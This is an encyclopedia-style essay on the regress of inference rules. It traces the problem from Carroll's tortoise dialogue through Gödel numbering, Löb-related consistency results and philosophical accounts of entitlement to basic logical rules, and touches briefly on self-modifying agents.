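# The regress of inference rules, from Carroll's tortoise to agents that cannot prove their successors sound

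## Inference rules, proof and soundness

The regress of inference rules is a problem in the philosophy of logic. Anyone who tries to justify the rules they reason by must reason to do so, and therefore relies on some rule they have not yet justified. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) gave the problem its best-known form, as a conversation in which an inference is never completed. Löb's theorem of 1955 is a closely related result in mathematical logic, and since 2013 researchers have encountered the difficulty again when designing agents that modify their own programs.

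In all of these cases, a reasoner uses rules that it cannot prove sound, meaning that it cannot prove they lead only to truths. It may still reach the same true conclusions and lack only the proof. Or the missing proof may change what it does and leave it worse off by its own standards. These two situations are easy to confuse because the complaint in both is that there is no proof.

### Statements and rules

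A statement can be true or false, and a person can accept it, doubt it or add it to a list. A rule of inference is a permitted step from statements already accepted to a new one. The standard example is modus ponens, which takes a reasoner from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Suppose someone at a party accepts that the last train leaves at eleven, and that if it leaves at eleven, they must go by half past ten. They conclude that they must go by half past ten. Modus ponens is the step from the first two statements to the third, and is not itself one of the statements.

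Accepting a statement about an inference rule is different from having the rule, and either can occur without the other. The statement that matches modus ponens is that whenever "P" and "if P then Q" are both true, "Q" is true. A person who accepts it has added one more statement to the list of those they accept, but still has to draw a conclusion from that list. They could know the statement by heart and fail to do so. Children draw conclusions by modus ponens years before anyone shows them the statement.

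To prove that a rule is sound is to prove a statement about the rule, and that proof itself uses rules. A doubter can ask for a proof that those rules are sound too. This leads to a justification regress, a series in which each justification, according to the doubter, needs another of the same kind.

### Where a chain of justifications can end

An endless series can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* notes that the axioms of arithmetic generate one, since every number has a successor, and few people have found this worrying. A problem arises when each member of the series has to get something from the next. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on endlessly. Anne now has sugar, nobody in the chain is a bag short, and the sugar seems to have come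 from nowhere. The same worry about justification, where each claim gets its justification from the next, is very old.

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, argued that every way of answering a demand for proof fails. If each proof needs another proof, we have no starting point. If the proof relies on the thing in question, neither can support the other. If the arguer assumes something without proof, an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right, and if assuming were good enough, the arguer could just assume the conclusion. Sextus recommended suspending judgement.

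In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle responded to two groups who believed that all understanding comes from demonstration. One group concluded that there is no understanding, because a chain of demonstrations either never ends or ends in something nobody has demonstrated. The other thought that demonstration could be circular. Aristotle rejected their shared premise and held that demonstration starts from principles that people understand without demonstrating them.

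The same three endings (an infinite series, a circle, a stopping point) still organise the debate in epistemology. Foundationalists accept a stopping point, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* describes theirs as the dominant view since Aristotle. They must explain why the stopping point is not arbitrary. A common answer is that a foundational belief has some merit other than the support of further reasons; it might, for instance, come from a reliable faculty. This answer works only if the believer does not have to know about the merit and cite it, because the merit would then be a further reason and the chain would not have stopped. That condition also matters for rules of inference.

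Coherentists accept a kind of circularity. They hold that a set of beliefs is justified as a whole, through the relations among its members, though most of them would not defend an argument that assumes its own conclusion. Infinitists, who are few, accept the endless series. Peter Klein revived their view in articles he began publishing in 1998. Infinitists grant that every chain of reasons anyone actually recites ends, and claim only that every reason in it is open to further legitimate challenge. An objection that goes back to Aristotle is that a finite mind cannot produce or grasp infinitely many reasons.

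Whether a regress does any damage also depends on what someone wanted from the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an old puzzle about what it is for a thing to have a property. One answer is that the thing is bound to the property, but being bound to something is a further fact of the same sort, so the account never finishes. This is fatal for someone who did not understand such facts and wanted an analysis of them, but it may be harmless for someone who understood them well enough and wanted to know what in the world makes them true. The same distinction can be applied to a regress of soundness proofs. The regress certainly defeats anyone who wanted every rule proved sound before using any, but it is much less clear that it is a problem for someone who wanted rules that work.

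### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

Logicians replace the disputed notion of justification with an exact definition of proof. A formal theory has a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference, and a machine can check whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. *Computability and Incompleteness* (Norrish, 2025) defines a proof as a sequence of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones. A theory "proves" a sentence φ if there is such a sequence ending in φ, whether or not anyone has found it.

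The most important theory here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, which *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) sketches. PA has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication, and most of its axioms are familiar facts about these. The subtler axioms concern induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. PA has a separate induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, though a machine can recognise any one of them.

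All of PA's formulas are about numbers. Kurt Gödel's device, in the 1931 paper containing his incompleteness theorems, was to assign numbers to formulas, so that a formula about numbers could double as a formula about formulas. In the scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* uses, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 5. The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as exponents on the first three primes packs them into a single number:

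2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430

The formula 0 = 0 has the number 2430, and factorising 2430 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a number too, and PA can express the relation "x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y", though the expression is unwieldy. The provability statement for φ, written □φ, is the sentence that some number stands in this relation to the number of φ. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that the notation is a little misleading, since □φ contains only the number of φ and not φ itself, so □(0 = 0) is a claim about 2430.

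Rules of inference can also be described in arithmetic. For modus ponens, there is a formula M(x, y, z) that is true exactly when x is the number of some sentence A, y is the number of "if A then B", and z is the number of B. If modus ponens is a system's only rule, and we replace it with axioms stating every truth about M, the system can no longer infer B from A and "if A then B", even though its axioms describe that step completely.

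A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove "0 = 1". The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses this in PA's own language. Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is never true. But as Norrish remarks, a consistent system can have false theorems.

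That consistency sentence, C, shows how different three easily confused claims can be: that C is true, that a theory proves C, and that a theory proves that C is provable.

C is true by the ordinary standards of mathematics. The natural numbers satisfy every axiom of PA, the inference rules derive only truths from truths, and "0 = 1" is false, so no proof of it exists. But PA does not prove C, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of consistency within any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the result concerns proof inside a particular system and leaves open whether mathematicians can establish the same sentence by other means.

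If we add the negation of C to PA as a new axiom, the enlarged theory is consistent, because otherwise PA would refute the new axiom and thereby prove C. The new axiom states that PA proves "0 = 1". The enlarged theory can prove that every sentence follows in PA from a contradiction, so it proves □φ for every sentence φ, including □C. A consistent theory therefore proves both that PA proves C, which PA does not, and that C is false, when C is true. For each particular number, the theory also proves that the number does not encode a proof of "0 = 1", even though its new axiom states that some number does.

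PA is sound, so whenever it proves □φ, a proof of φ really exists, and PA therefore proves φ as well. Whether PA also proves the statement "if □φ then φ" is a separate question, which Löb's theorem settles.

### What a missing proof costs

Mathematicians have proved PA consistent several times. The argument from the natural numbers can be carried out in ordinary set theory. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof that, in Chow's presentation, needs only a very weak theory of arithmetic plus one principle about descending sequences of nested lists. The combined system and PA each prove some statements that the other cannot. But any such proof assumes something, and a doubter can ask for a proof that the assumption is safe. A theory that proved its own consistency would not help much either, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

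Some mathematicians have seriously doubted that PA is consistent. Nelson (2015), in *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic*, complained that no proof of PA's consistency uses only methods that all mathematicians accept. In September 2011 he had announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim but continued to regard the question as open.

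A bookkeeper can add 2,417 and 385 to get 2,802 without being able to prove that arithmetic is consistent. Learning Gentzen's consistency proof would not change the total. The demand for a proof is intelligible, but the accounts do not depend on the bookkeeper's ability to meet it.

When an agent lacks a proof that someone asks for, its absence causes a performance failure if the agent achieves less without it, measured by the agent's own goal. If the agent acts as well without the proof, there is only an unmet demand for proof. The test is to compare the agent's results with and without the proof, keeping its goal and situation the same, including the rules it actually reasons by.

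The rules have to stay fixed because bad rules themselves do harm. *Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) examines a dispute from Ludwig Wittgenstein's 1939 Cambridge lectures. Alan Turing objected that engineers who calculate with an inconsistent system might build a bridge that falls down. Wittgenstein answered that bridges fall because someone has used a wrong natural law or multiplied wrongly. The philosopher Charles Chihara later sided with Turing and added that engineers might correctly follow rules that are unsound. Matthíasson replies on Wittgenstein's behalf that if the rules forbid drawing conclusions from a contradiction, engineers who do so have miscalculated.

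Chihara's possibility seems real for unsound rules in general, whatever one says about contradictions. Anyone would count a fallen bridge as a performance failure, but it fell because the rules were unsound. Had the rules been sound, the same calculations would have been correct even without a proof of soundness. Looking for a proof can still be worth the engineers' time, because the search may expose a fault and lead them to change the rules. That benefit comes from having better rules, and it gives no reason to think that someone whose rules are already sound calculates any worse for being unable to prove it.

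Suppose instead that the bookkeeper has the same column, rules of addition and goal of accurate books, but refuses to enter any total before seeing a proof, from premises beyond all doubt, that arithmetic is consistent. The bookkeeper would write 2,802 if given the proof, but leaves the page blank without it. By the test, this is now a performance failure, and the policy of waiting for proof causes it, since the addition was correct all along. An agent that may change its own program only after proving the change safe has a policy of the same general kind, though a careless change to a program can do far more damage than a wrong total.

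## Carroll's dialogue and the regress of premises

Lewis Carroll was the pen name of Charles Dodgson, an Oxford mathematician who spent much of his later life on logic. His dialogue fills about three pages of the philosophical journal *Mind*. It borrows its characters from Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles can never overtake a tortoise because he must first cover an endless series of ever shorter distances. In Carroll's version, Achilles has caught the tortoise and is sitting on its back. The tortoise offers to describe a racecourse with infinitely many distances, each longer than the last, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps.

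### The dialogue

The racecourse is a short piece of reasoning from the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which Achilles writes in his notebook:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to one another.

Both characters agree that Z follows from A and B. The tortoise then describes two readers who might not yet accept Z. One accepts the conditional that if A and B are true then Z must be true, but does not accept A and B. The other accepts A and B but not the conditional. Achilles concedes that neither reader is yet under any logical necessity to accept Z. The tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and force it, by logic, to accept Z.

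Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a conditional, C: if premises A and B are true, conclusion Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C once it is written in the notebook. Achilles says that the tortoise must now accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The tortoise points out that this is another conditional, and that someone who failed to see its truth might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. Achilles therefore asks it to grant D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants D but still does not accept Z. When Achilles protests that logic would force it to, the tortoise has him write down another premise, E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. The narrator returns some months later and finds them still adding premises. By the tortoise's count, they have just written step 1,001, with several million to come.

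Achilles concedes the argument earlier than he notices. Of the two readers he excused, one rejected the premises and the other rejected the conditional. Once the tortoise has accepted C, it rejects neither, and Achilles could have said that the readers' excuse no longer applies. Instead he allows that someone who accepts A, B and C may still need one more statement.

The tortoise describes a race-course in which each distance is longer than the one before, and the conditionals grow in the same way. If Achilles wrote them out in full, without the letters, D would have to repeat the whole of C, and E would have to repeat both C and D. C would contain 3 appearances of the three original sentences, D would contain 6 and E would contain 12. The number doubles with each new conditional, so the twentieth would contain more than one and a half million.

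### The same exchange as a computation

A program with no rules of inference could still store statements and report whether a given statement is on its list. If someone gives it A, B, C and n further conditionals of the tortoise's kind, the list contains A, B and n + 1 conditionals. Z is none of these, so it is not on the list, however large n is.

A second program has the same list and applies modus ponens. It looks for a conditional whose "if" part consists of statements already on the list, and adds the "then" part. (A stricter system would first use another rule to join A and B into one statement.) With only A and B, the program finds no conditional and does nothing. Once C is on the list, it adds Z in a single step. D and E would only let it add Z again.

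This program needed C only because modus ponens was its one rule. A program with a rule for applying general statements to particular cases could go straight from A and B to Z. Designers of logical systems have some choice about whether to make something an axiom or a rule. Gottlob Frege's system of 1879 has an axiom for contraposition, which connects "if b then a" with "if not a then not b", and his system of 1893 has a rule instead. A rule that replaces an axiom works by itself, but an axiom that replaces a rule needs some other rule to apply it.

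The tortoise follows the conversation and concludes that it need not grant Z until it has granted E, so it is not much like the program without rules. A closer model is a program that has modus ponens but may add Z only when its list contains a conditional whose "if" part covers everything on the list. C covers A and B but not itself, and D covers A, B and C but not itself. Each new conditional leaves itself out in the same way, so after n of them this program also holds n + 3 statements and no Z. It has had the premises it needs since C was added, and would add Z at once if someone removed the condition. If the program's goal is to reach Z, the condition causes a performance failure.

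### The premise that starts the regress

The tortoise's case has four steps:

1. The tortoise accepts A and B, and Z follows from them.
2. Nobody has to accept a conclusion before accepting that it follows from their premises.
3. To accept that it follows is to accept a conditional as a further premise.
4. With that premise added, the set of premises is a new one, and step 2 applies to it again.

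So nobody ever has to accept Z, however many conditionals they accept.

The second and third steps together start the regress by requiring anyone who accepts an inference to accept its validity as a further premise. Rejecting either half of that requirement stops the regress. If a reasoner need not accept the inference's validity first, the tortoise should have gone from A and B to Z. If a reasoner must accept it, but not as a premise, the tortoise met the requirement when it granted C, and its premises were still only A and B.

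Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, argues that someone who says "therefore" presupposes that the conclusion follows from the premises. In the same way, a person who says that their sister is late presupposes that they have a sister, and takes this for granted without offering it as a reason for anything. If Pavese is right, Achilles went wrong when he let the tortoise turn a presupposition into a premise.

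The third step sounds reasonable because an extra premise often does fill a gap. Suppose someone argues that the ice is two centimetres thick, so it will not hold a skater. A listener might want to add that ice this thin never holds a skater, and that one addition is enough. The argument from A and B, however, had no gap, because Z already followed from them. C, D, E and all the later premises are true, but the argument does not need them, so it is harmless that they go on forever, as the numbers do.

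*Carroll's Regress Times Three* (2023) traces the regress to a confusion between a test that a good argument must pass and the content of the argument. The same confusion can produce a regress for other tests. If premises must be relevant, for example, someone might insist on adding the premise that they are relevant, then have to add that this new premise is relevant too, and so on, without explaining anything.

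### What Carroll intended

Francine Abeles and Amirouche Moktefi (2016), who edited a special issue of the journal *The Carrollian* on the dialogue, report that it drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime. His previous piece for *Mind*, a puzzle about a barbershop, had immediately drawn responses from serious logicians. He had also argued with John Cook Wilson, the professor of logic at Oxford, from 1892 to 1894. Abeles and Moktefi see the dialogue as part of his long interest in conditionals, but many scholars believe he had no specific purpose in writing it.

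Carroll's only known comments on the dialogue's purpose are in his correspondence with G. F. Stout, the editor of *Mind*. He explained that the paradox depends on a distinction between three propositions: the "if" part of a conditional, the "then" part, and the validity of the step from one to the other. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, reads this as Carroll's own version of the distinction between premises and rules. The letter seems to support only part of that reading. Carroll did separate validity from the premises, but he called it a proposition, and the regress depends on treating it as one. Timothy Smiley thought in 1995 that Carroll had failed to distinguish a deduction from the statement of a conditional. The remark to Stout does not settle whether Carroll made this mistake or wrote the dialogue to expose it.

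Later readers have had a free hand. Besson (2019), in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, remarks that there are as many interpretations as interpreters.

### Rules and premises

Most readers take the dialogue to show that a rule of inference is not a premise. As far as Besson knows, G. E. Moore was the first to publish the point, in a paper of 1902–1903. Bertrand Russell made it in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), where he distinguished "implies" from "therefore". Someone who says "it is raining, therefore the match is off" asserts both that it is raining and that the match is off, while someone who says that if it rains the match is off asserts neither. Russell's principles of logic included the truth that p, together with "p implies q", implies q. He saw that this truth alone gives only longer and longer implications and never the assertion of q. Asserting q requires a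 principle that lets us drop a true hypothesis and assert what follows from it, and Russell admitted that this principle "eludes formal statement".

Carroll's conditional, C, concerns one argument about one triangle and, as Besson points out, is not about how to reason. It corresponds to a single application of a rule. Achilles never writes down the rule itself, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that he puts a rule among the premises.

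Gilbert Ryle moved the story to a classroom in his 1946 paper "Knowing How and Knowing That", which the blog post *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) quotes at length. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil learns this and recites it alongside the premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding more conditionals does not help. Ryle writes, "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason." On Ryle's view, knowing a rule of inference means being able to draw conclusions with it.

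Jason Stanley objected in *Know How* (2011) that Ryle assumes that knowledge of truths has no effect on behaviour. The blog post answers that what the pupil knows does affect his behaviour, since he recites and considers the propositions. He fails only to acknowledge that the conclusion follows. This seems a fair defence of Ryle's example, but it does not refute Stanley's position that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowledge of truths. Besson (2025), in *Knowing how to reason logically*, also finds Ryle's account inadequate, although the regress was Ryle's main reason for holding it. Ryle elsewhere described modus ponens as a ticket that permits the journey from premises to conclusion. Peter Geach replied that a valid inference needs no such licence, just as it needs no extra premise.

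Peter Winch drew a broader lesson in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He thought that no logical formula can represent the actual process of drawing an inference, and that learning to infer is learning to do something. He extended this to every activity that has rules, and concluded that no set of explicit precepts can sum up such an activity. A cookery book, for example, cannot include a further instruction for carrying out each of its instructions.

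Pavese accepts that rules differ from statements but does not think this explains how anyone argues by a rule. The usual answer is that people follow the rule. If following it only means being disposed to act in accordance with it, the answer redescribes the ability it was meant to explain. If it means letting one's grasp of the rule guide the step, the reasoner has to apply something general to the case at hand, and this looks like another inference.

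### Logic by convention

W. V. Quine used a similar regress in "Truth by Convention" (1936) against the view that logic is true by convention. Rudolf Carnap was the best-known defender of that view. There are infinitely many logical truths, and nobody could lay them down one at a time, so any convention would have to be general.

Suppose a community stipulates that "if" is to have whatever meaning makes "Q" true whenever "P" and "if P then Q" are true. Its members accept that it is day, and that if it is day, it is light, and they want to use the convention to establish that it is light. They might argue that the convention covers every pair of sentences of a certain form, that these two sentences have that form, and that it is therefore true that it is light. But this argument moves from a general statement to a particular case, which requires the logic that the convention was meant to create.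 If they adopt a second convention to permit the inference, they will need to apply that one as well. Quine concludes, in the sentence that Fox (2010) quotes, that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

The regress argument works against conventions that people must state before they can follow them, but people also follow unstated conventions. Two people who pass each other in a corridor may both keep to the right for years before either puts it into words. Quine recognised that logic might be conventional in this way, but he thought that calling it conventional added nothing to the observation that people firmly accept it. This is a weaker objection than the regress, which would make the theory impossible and not just uninformative.

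Saul Kripke developed a related argument in unpublished work, which Romina Padro reconstructed in 2015. Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, illustrates it with a person who has never inferred anything about a particular case from a statement about everything. This person believes that everything is extended in space. We teach them the principle that whatever is true of everything is true of each particular thing, and then ask whether a certain atom is extended. To use the principle, they must apply it to this atom, which is the kind of step they have never taken. So a person can adopt the principle only if they already reason this way, in which case they do not need to.

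Besson replies that Padro and Kripke are wrong to assume that people reason by applying general principles to particular arguments. Someone may see that a particular argument is valid without deriving this from anything more general. This seems right about ordinary reasoners, who rarely think about principles. The reply is less helpful for the person in the example, who cannot make the inference in any particular case and will not learn to do so by hearing the principle.

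### Beliefs and inferring

Barry Stroud's "Inference, Belief, and Understanding" (1979) is about what it takes for someone to believe one thing on the basis of another. Someone could believe A and B, yet believe Z only because they had measured the two sides with a ruler. Even if they also believed that A and B imply Z, and accepted D and E too, they might still believe Z only because of the measurement, so no list of beliefs settles whether they inferred Z. Stroud concluded that inferring must involve something besides accepting further propositions.

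Some philosophers think the missing element is understanding. Max Black held that we cannot even describe a person who understands and accepts "P" and "if P then Q" but does not accept "Q", and Engel thinks that Stroud's view was basically the same. On this view, the tortoise is either insincere or does not know what "if" means. This is plausible for short, obvious inferences, but it cannot be true of everything that follows from what we accept. If it were, nobody who understood the axioms of geometry would ever be surprised by a theorem.

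Engel thinks a more stubborn doubt remains. The tortoise could agree that A and B imply Z, and even that it would be reasonable to believe Z, and still ask what is supposed to move it to believe Z. Simon Blackburn constructed a practical version in 1995. A diner prefers lettuce to souvlaki, and it is time to order. We can add the premise that it is right to have this preference, and any number of similar premises, but the diner may still not order. Blackburn concluded that deliberation ends only with the help of something that facts and reasons do not control.

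The program that applies modus ponens adds Z to its list because its instructions make it do so. It doesn't also need a statement on the list saying that it should follow them. Whether a person could infer in the same way is more controversial, since many philosophers think that people who infer must in some sense take their premises to support the conclusion.

### Explaining and justifying the step

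Quincy Crawford's Oxford talk, *Carroll's Regress and Strict Monism*, gives the dialogue a much more radical reading. Crawford takes the tortoise to be asking what makes one statement follow from others. Achilles can answer only by mentioning further cases of the same relation. On this reading, Carroll rejected logical consequence as incoherent because nobody can explain it. An obvious objection is that Carroll would have needed logical consequence to argue for this. Crawford answers that the doubt extends to whether there are distinct meanings at all, and that Carroll ends up close to the philosopher Michael Della Rocca's strict monism about meaning.

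The text gives little reason to attribute to Carroll the implausible conclusion that nothing follows from anything. At the start, the tortoise itself proposes that Z follows logically from A and B. When it later asks "And why must I?", it is asking why it has to accept Z. Carroll also published the first part of a textbook, *Symbolic Logic*, in 1896, which would be strange if he had just concluded that nothing follows from anything.

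William Wisdom had a more moderate proposal in a short paper of 1974, "Lewis Carroll's Infinite Regress". According to Rapaport (2010), in *Lewis Carroll*, a message to students at the University at Buffalo, Wisdom agreed that rules cannot be premises. He also thought that the regress shows that we cannot justify modus ponens by giving further arguments of the same sort. We have to justify it semantically, by showing that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. A truth table does this by listing every combination of truth and falsity for P and Q:

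| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the truth table, "P" and "if P then Q" are both true only in the first row, where Q is also true, so modus ponens preserves truth. Inferring "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q" does not, because in the third row both premises are true and P is false.

Reasoning from the truth table already requires modus ponens. A person must argue that if both premises are true, we are in the first row; that both premises are true; and that we are therefore in the first row. The table still gives anyone who can already reason this way a good explanation of why the rule works. But the tortoise could copy out all four rows, agree that modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood, and ask Achilles to write that down as another premise.

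## What entitles a reasoner to its basic rules

The truth-table argument for modus ponens cannot persuade the tortoise, but most people who encounter the argument already reason by modus ponens and want to know whether they are right to. They have reason to ask, because people can also follow a bad rule without stating it, and so reason badly without ever getting stuck as the tortoise did. For example, someone might habitually infer "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q". They know that if it has rained, the street is wet, so when they see a wet street they conclude at once that it has rained, although a burst pipe would have the same effect.

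### Arguments that use the rule they defend

The truth-table argument that modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood itself uses modus ponens. Philosophers call an argument rule-circular when it uses the rule it defends. A rule-circular argument does not have its conclusion among its premises, unlike the cruder kind of circular argument, which can reach any conclusion by assuming it.

*Knowledge of Logic* (Boghossian 2001) defends rule-circular arguments, partly because the alternatives look worse. If modus ponens is our only basic rule, any argument for it must use it. Justifying logic by experience, as Quine proposed, also takes a good deal of logic, because someone has to work out which combination of scientific theory and logic best fits our observations. So if nobody may use a rule in arguing for it, nobody can justify any belief about basic logic. A sceptic who welcomes this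 result has reached it by deduction, and if it is correct, deduction gives nobody a reason to believe it.

Michael Dummett, whom Boghossian quotes, distinguished two people who might ask for an argument that modus ponens is valid. If the argument itself uses modus ponens, someone who seriously doubts the rule will reject that step. A philosopher who relies on the rule and wants to understand why it is valid can accept the step and learn something. Dogramaci (2010) writes in *Knowledge of Validity* that defenders of such rule-circular arguments do not recommend them against sceptics, and claim only that we can use them to justify beliefs about our own rules. Boghossian agrees that the argument is useless against a sceptic, though he doubts that anyone can explain why a logical law is true. He concludes that a person can have a good reason that would not persuade a determined doubter. He thinks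 the same is probably true of our reasons for believing that other people have minds.

Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction is as hard to justify as induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Part of her case is that a fallacious rule can pass the same test as modus ponens. She used the wet-street rule, which she called "modus morons":

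1. Suppose that "Q" is true and that "if P then Q" is true.
2. Since "Q" is true, the following holds: if "if P then Q" is true, then "Q" is true.
3. By the truth table, if "P" is true, then the statement in line 2 holds.
4. So "P" is true.

The first three lines are correct. Line 3 is a conditional with line 4 as its "if" part and line 2 as its "then" part, so the last step applies modus morons. A person who reasons by that rule can therefore defend it just as we defend modus ponens.

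The same truth table contains a counterexample to modus morons in the row where P is false and Q is true, so this person could find evidence against the rule. But the original argument still fails, because modus ponens can't be the better rule on the grounds that it supports itself. In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, Huber (2017) proposes that induction has a deductive justification relative to one end and deduction has an inductive justification relative to another, but neither justification would help someone who distrusted both practices.

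Boghossian calls the difficulty "bad company" and gives two more examples. One is Marcus Giaquinto's rule, which permits inferring "all snow is white" from any statement. A defender of the rule can assume P and apply the rule to infer that all snow is white. The defender then concludes that if P, then all snow is white, and since P could be anything, that the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

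The other example uses "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. Its rules allow one to infer "P tonk Q" from "P", and "Q" from "P tonk Q". Together they lead from "it is Tuesday" to "it is Tuesday tonk the moon is cheese", and from there to "the moon is cheese". Crispin Wright pointed out that people who already reasoned with tonk could defend it in the usual way. They would explain that "P tonk Q" is true exactly when "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. Supposing that "P" is true, they would use their own rule to infer that "P" is true tonk "Q" is true, and conclude that "P tonk Q" is true.

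### Rules that fix the meaning of a word

Boghossian answers the bad-company objection by restricting which rules may support themselves. He thinks that a logical word gets its meaning from certain inferences involving it. On this view, someone with no tendency to infer by modus ponens could not think "if P then Q", and so could not wonder whether modus ponens was valid. He concludes that when a rule fixes the meaning of one of people's words, they are entitled to use it before they have any argument for it. If they then construct a rule-circular argument for the rule, it gives them a reason to believe the rule is valid.

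Giaquinto's rule fails this condition because nobody needs it to understand "all", "snow" or "white". Tonk fails because no truth table fits it, so its rules do not give it a meaning. One rule requires "P tonk Q" to be true whenever P is true, and the other requires it to be false whenever Q is false. If P is true and Q is false, "P tonk Q" would have to be both true and false.

Other bad rules belong to words that do seem to have a meaning. Dummett's example was "boche", an abusive word for Germans. People who used it were willing to infer that anyone German was boche and that anyone boche was cruel. Adopting a word did not entitle them to conclude that Germans are cruel. Boghossian found it still too weak to require that the rules never lead from truths to falsehoods. He invented the word "flurg", with rules for inferring that any elliptic curve is flurg and that anything flurg corresponds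 to a modular form. These rules never lead to a falsehood, but together they imply that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form. This is the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a very hard theorem that Andrew Wiles had to prove in part to reach Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody is entitled to infer it just by inventing a word.

Boghossian revised his account in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a 2003 symposium with Williamson. He calls a concept defective if it forecloses a question that a cautious version would have left open. Someone who wanted the word "flurg", for example, could have introduced it cautiously, by stipulating that if some property links elliptic curves to modular forms in this way, "flurg" will name it. That leaves open whether there is such a property. But "if" has no cautious version for someone whose basic vocabulary includes it, because they would need the word to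 state the condition. So they cannot be at fault for using modus ponens.

This shows only that the reasoner is blameless, not that the rule is good. Boghossian says he is concerned only with blamelessness, and leaves open whether an inference must also be valid to justify its conclusion. A reasoner who could not do without some invalid rule would apparently be blameless too.

Williamson's half of *Blind Reasoning* challenges Boghossian's account of what it takes to possess a concept. The challenge is serious because some logicians reject modus ponens, such as the advocates of the Logic of Paradox, whom Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) mention in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*. It would be odd to tell these logicians that they do not understand "if". Boghossian could answer that they mean something different by it, but then their long dispute with other logicians would be a misunderstanding.

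### Entitlement without evidence

Wright proposed a more general kind of entitlement in his 2004 paper "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?". Every inquiry takes something for granted. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature assumes that the thermometer works, and could check it only by trusting another instrument. Wright holds that people can be entitled to trust something without evidence if they have no good reason to doubt it and any attempt to establish it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure. Basic rules of inference seem to qualify, and philosophers have applied similar ideas to the soundness of arithmetic.

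Critics object that Wright's entitlement makes it sensible to follow a rule without making the rule any more likely to lead to truths. Wright can accept much of this objection, because he claims an entitlement only to trust, which is weaker than belief, and because a person who trusted nothing without evidence could never investigate anything. That seems a good reason to keep reasoning, but a weaker reason to prefer one rule to another. Someone who grew up with modus morons and never noticed a counterexample might also have no reason to doubt it and nothing more secure to check it against.

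Gilbert Harman is more permissive still. He thinks people may keep whatever beliefs and methods they start with until a specific challenge arises, usually a conflict among them, and that only changes to them need justification. Boghossian replies that we need some logic to tell whether beliefs conflict, and that Harman has therefore assumed which rules are good.

One could also just list the rules that need no support. Boghossian finds this unsatisfying because a rule must have some feature that qualifies it for the list. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, object similarly to the claim that justification has to stop somewhere. They agree that nobody can be required to have a non-circular justification for every rule, but do not think that settles the matter. Schechter, in *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought*, asks what explains why we are justified in using some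 rules and not others. The reasoner need not be able to cite the explanation. Similarly, foundationalists hold that whatever justifies a basic belief need not be one of the believer's reasons.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian argues, using an example like the following, that validity, an obvious candidate for that merit, is not enough. Suppose that in 1950 someone picked three positive whole numbers x, y and z, and a whole number n greater than 2, and inferred from this alone that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. The inference was valid, as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem later showed, but the person had no idea that the conclusion followed. Some philosophers would count only simple valid inferences. Boghossian suspects that "simple" here means "easily seen to be valid", in which case the entitlement comes from seeing that the inference is valid.

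Perhaps, then, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian accepts a condition of this kind, which he later named the taking condition. It has some appeal as an account of inference because it distinguishes inferring from being reminded. If the smell of chlorine reminds someone of a dental appointment, they have not inferred that they have one.

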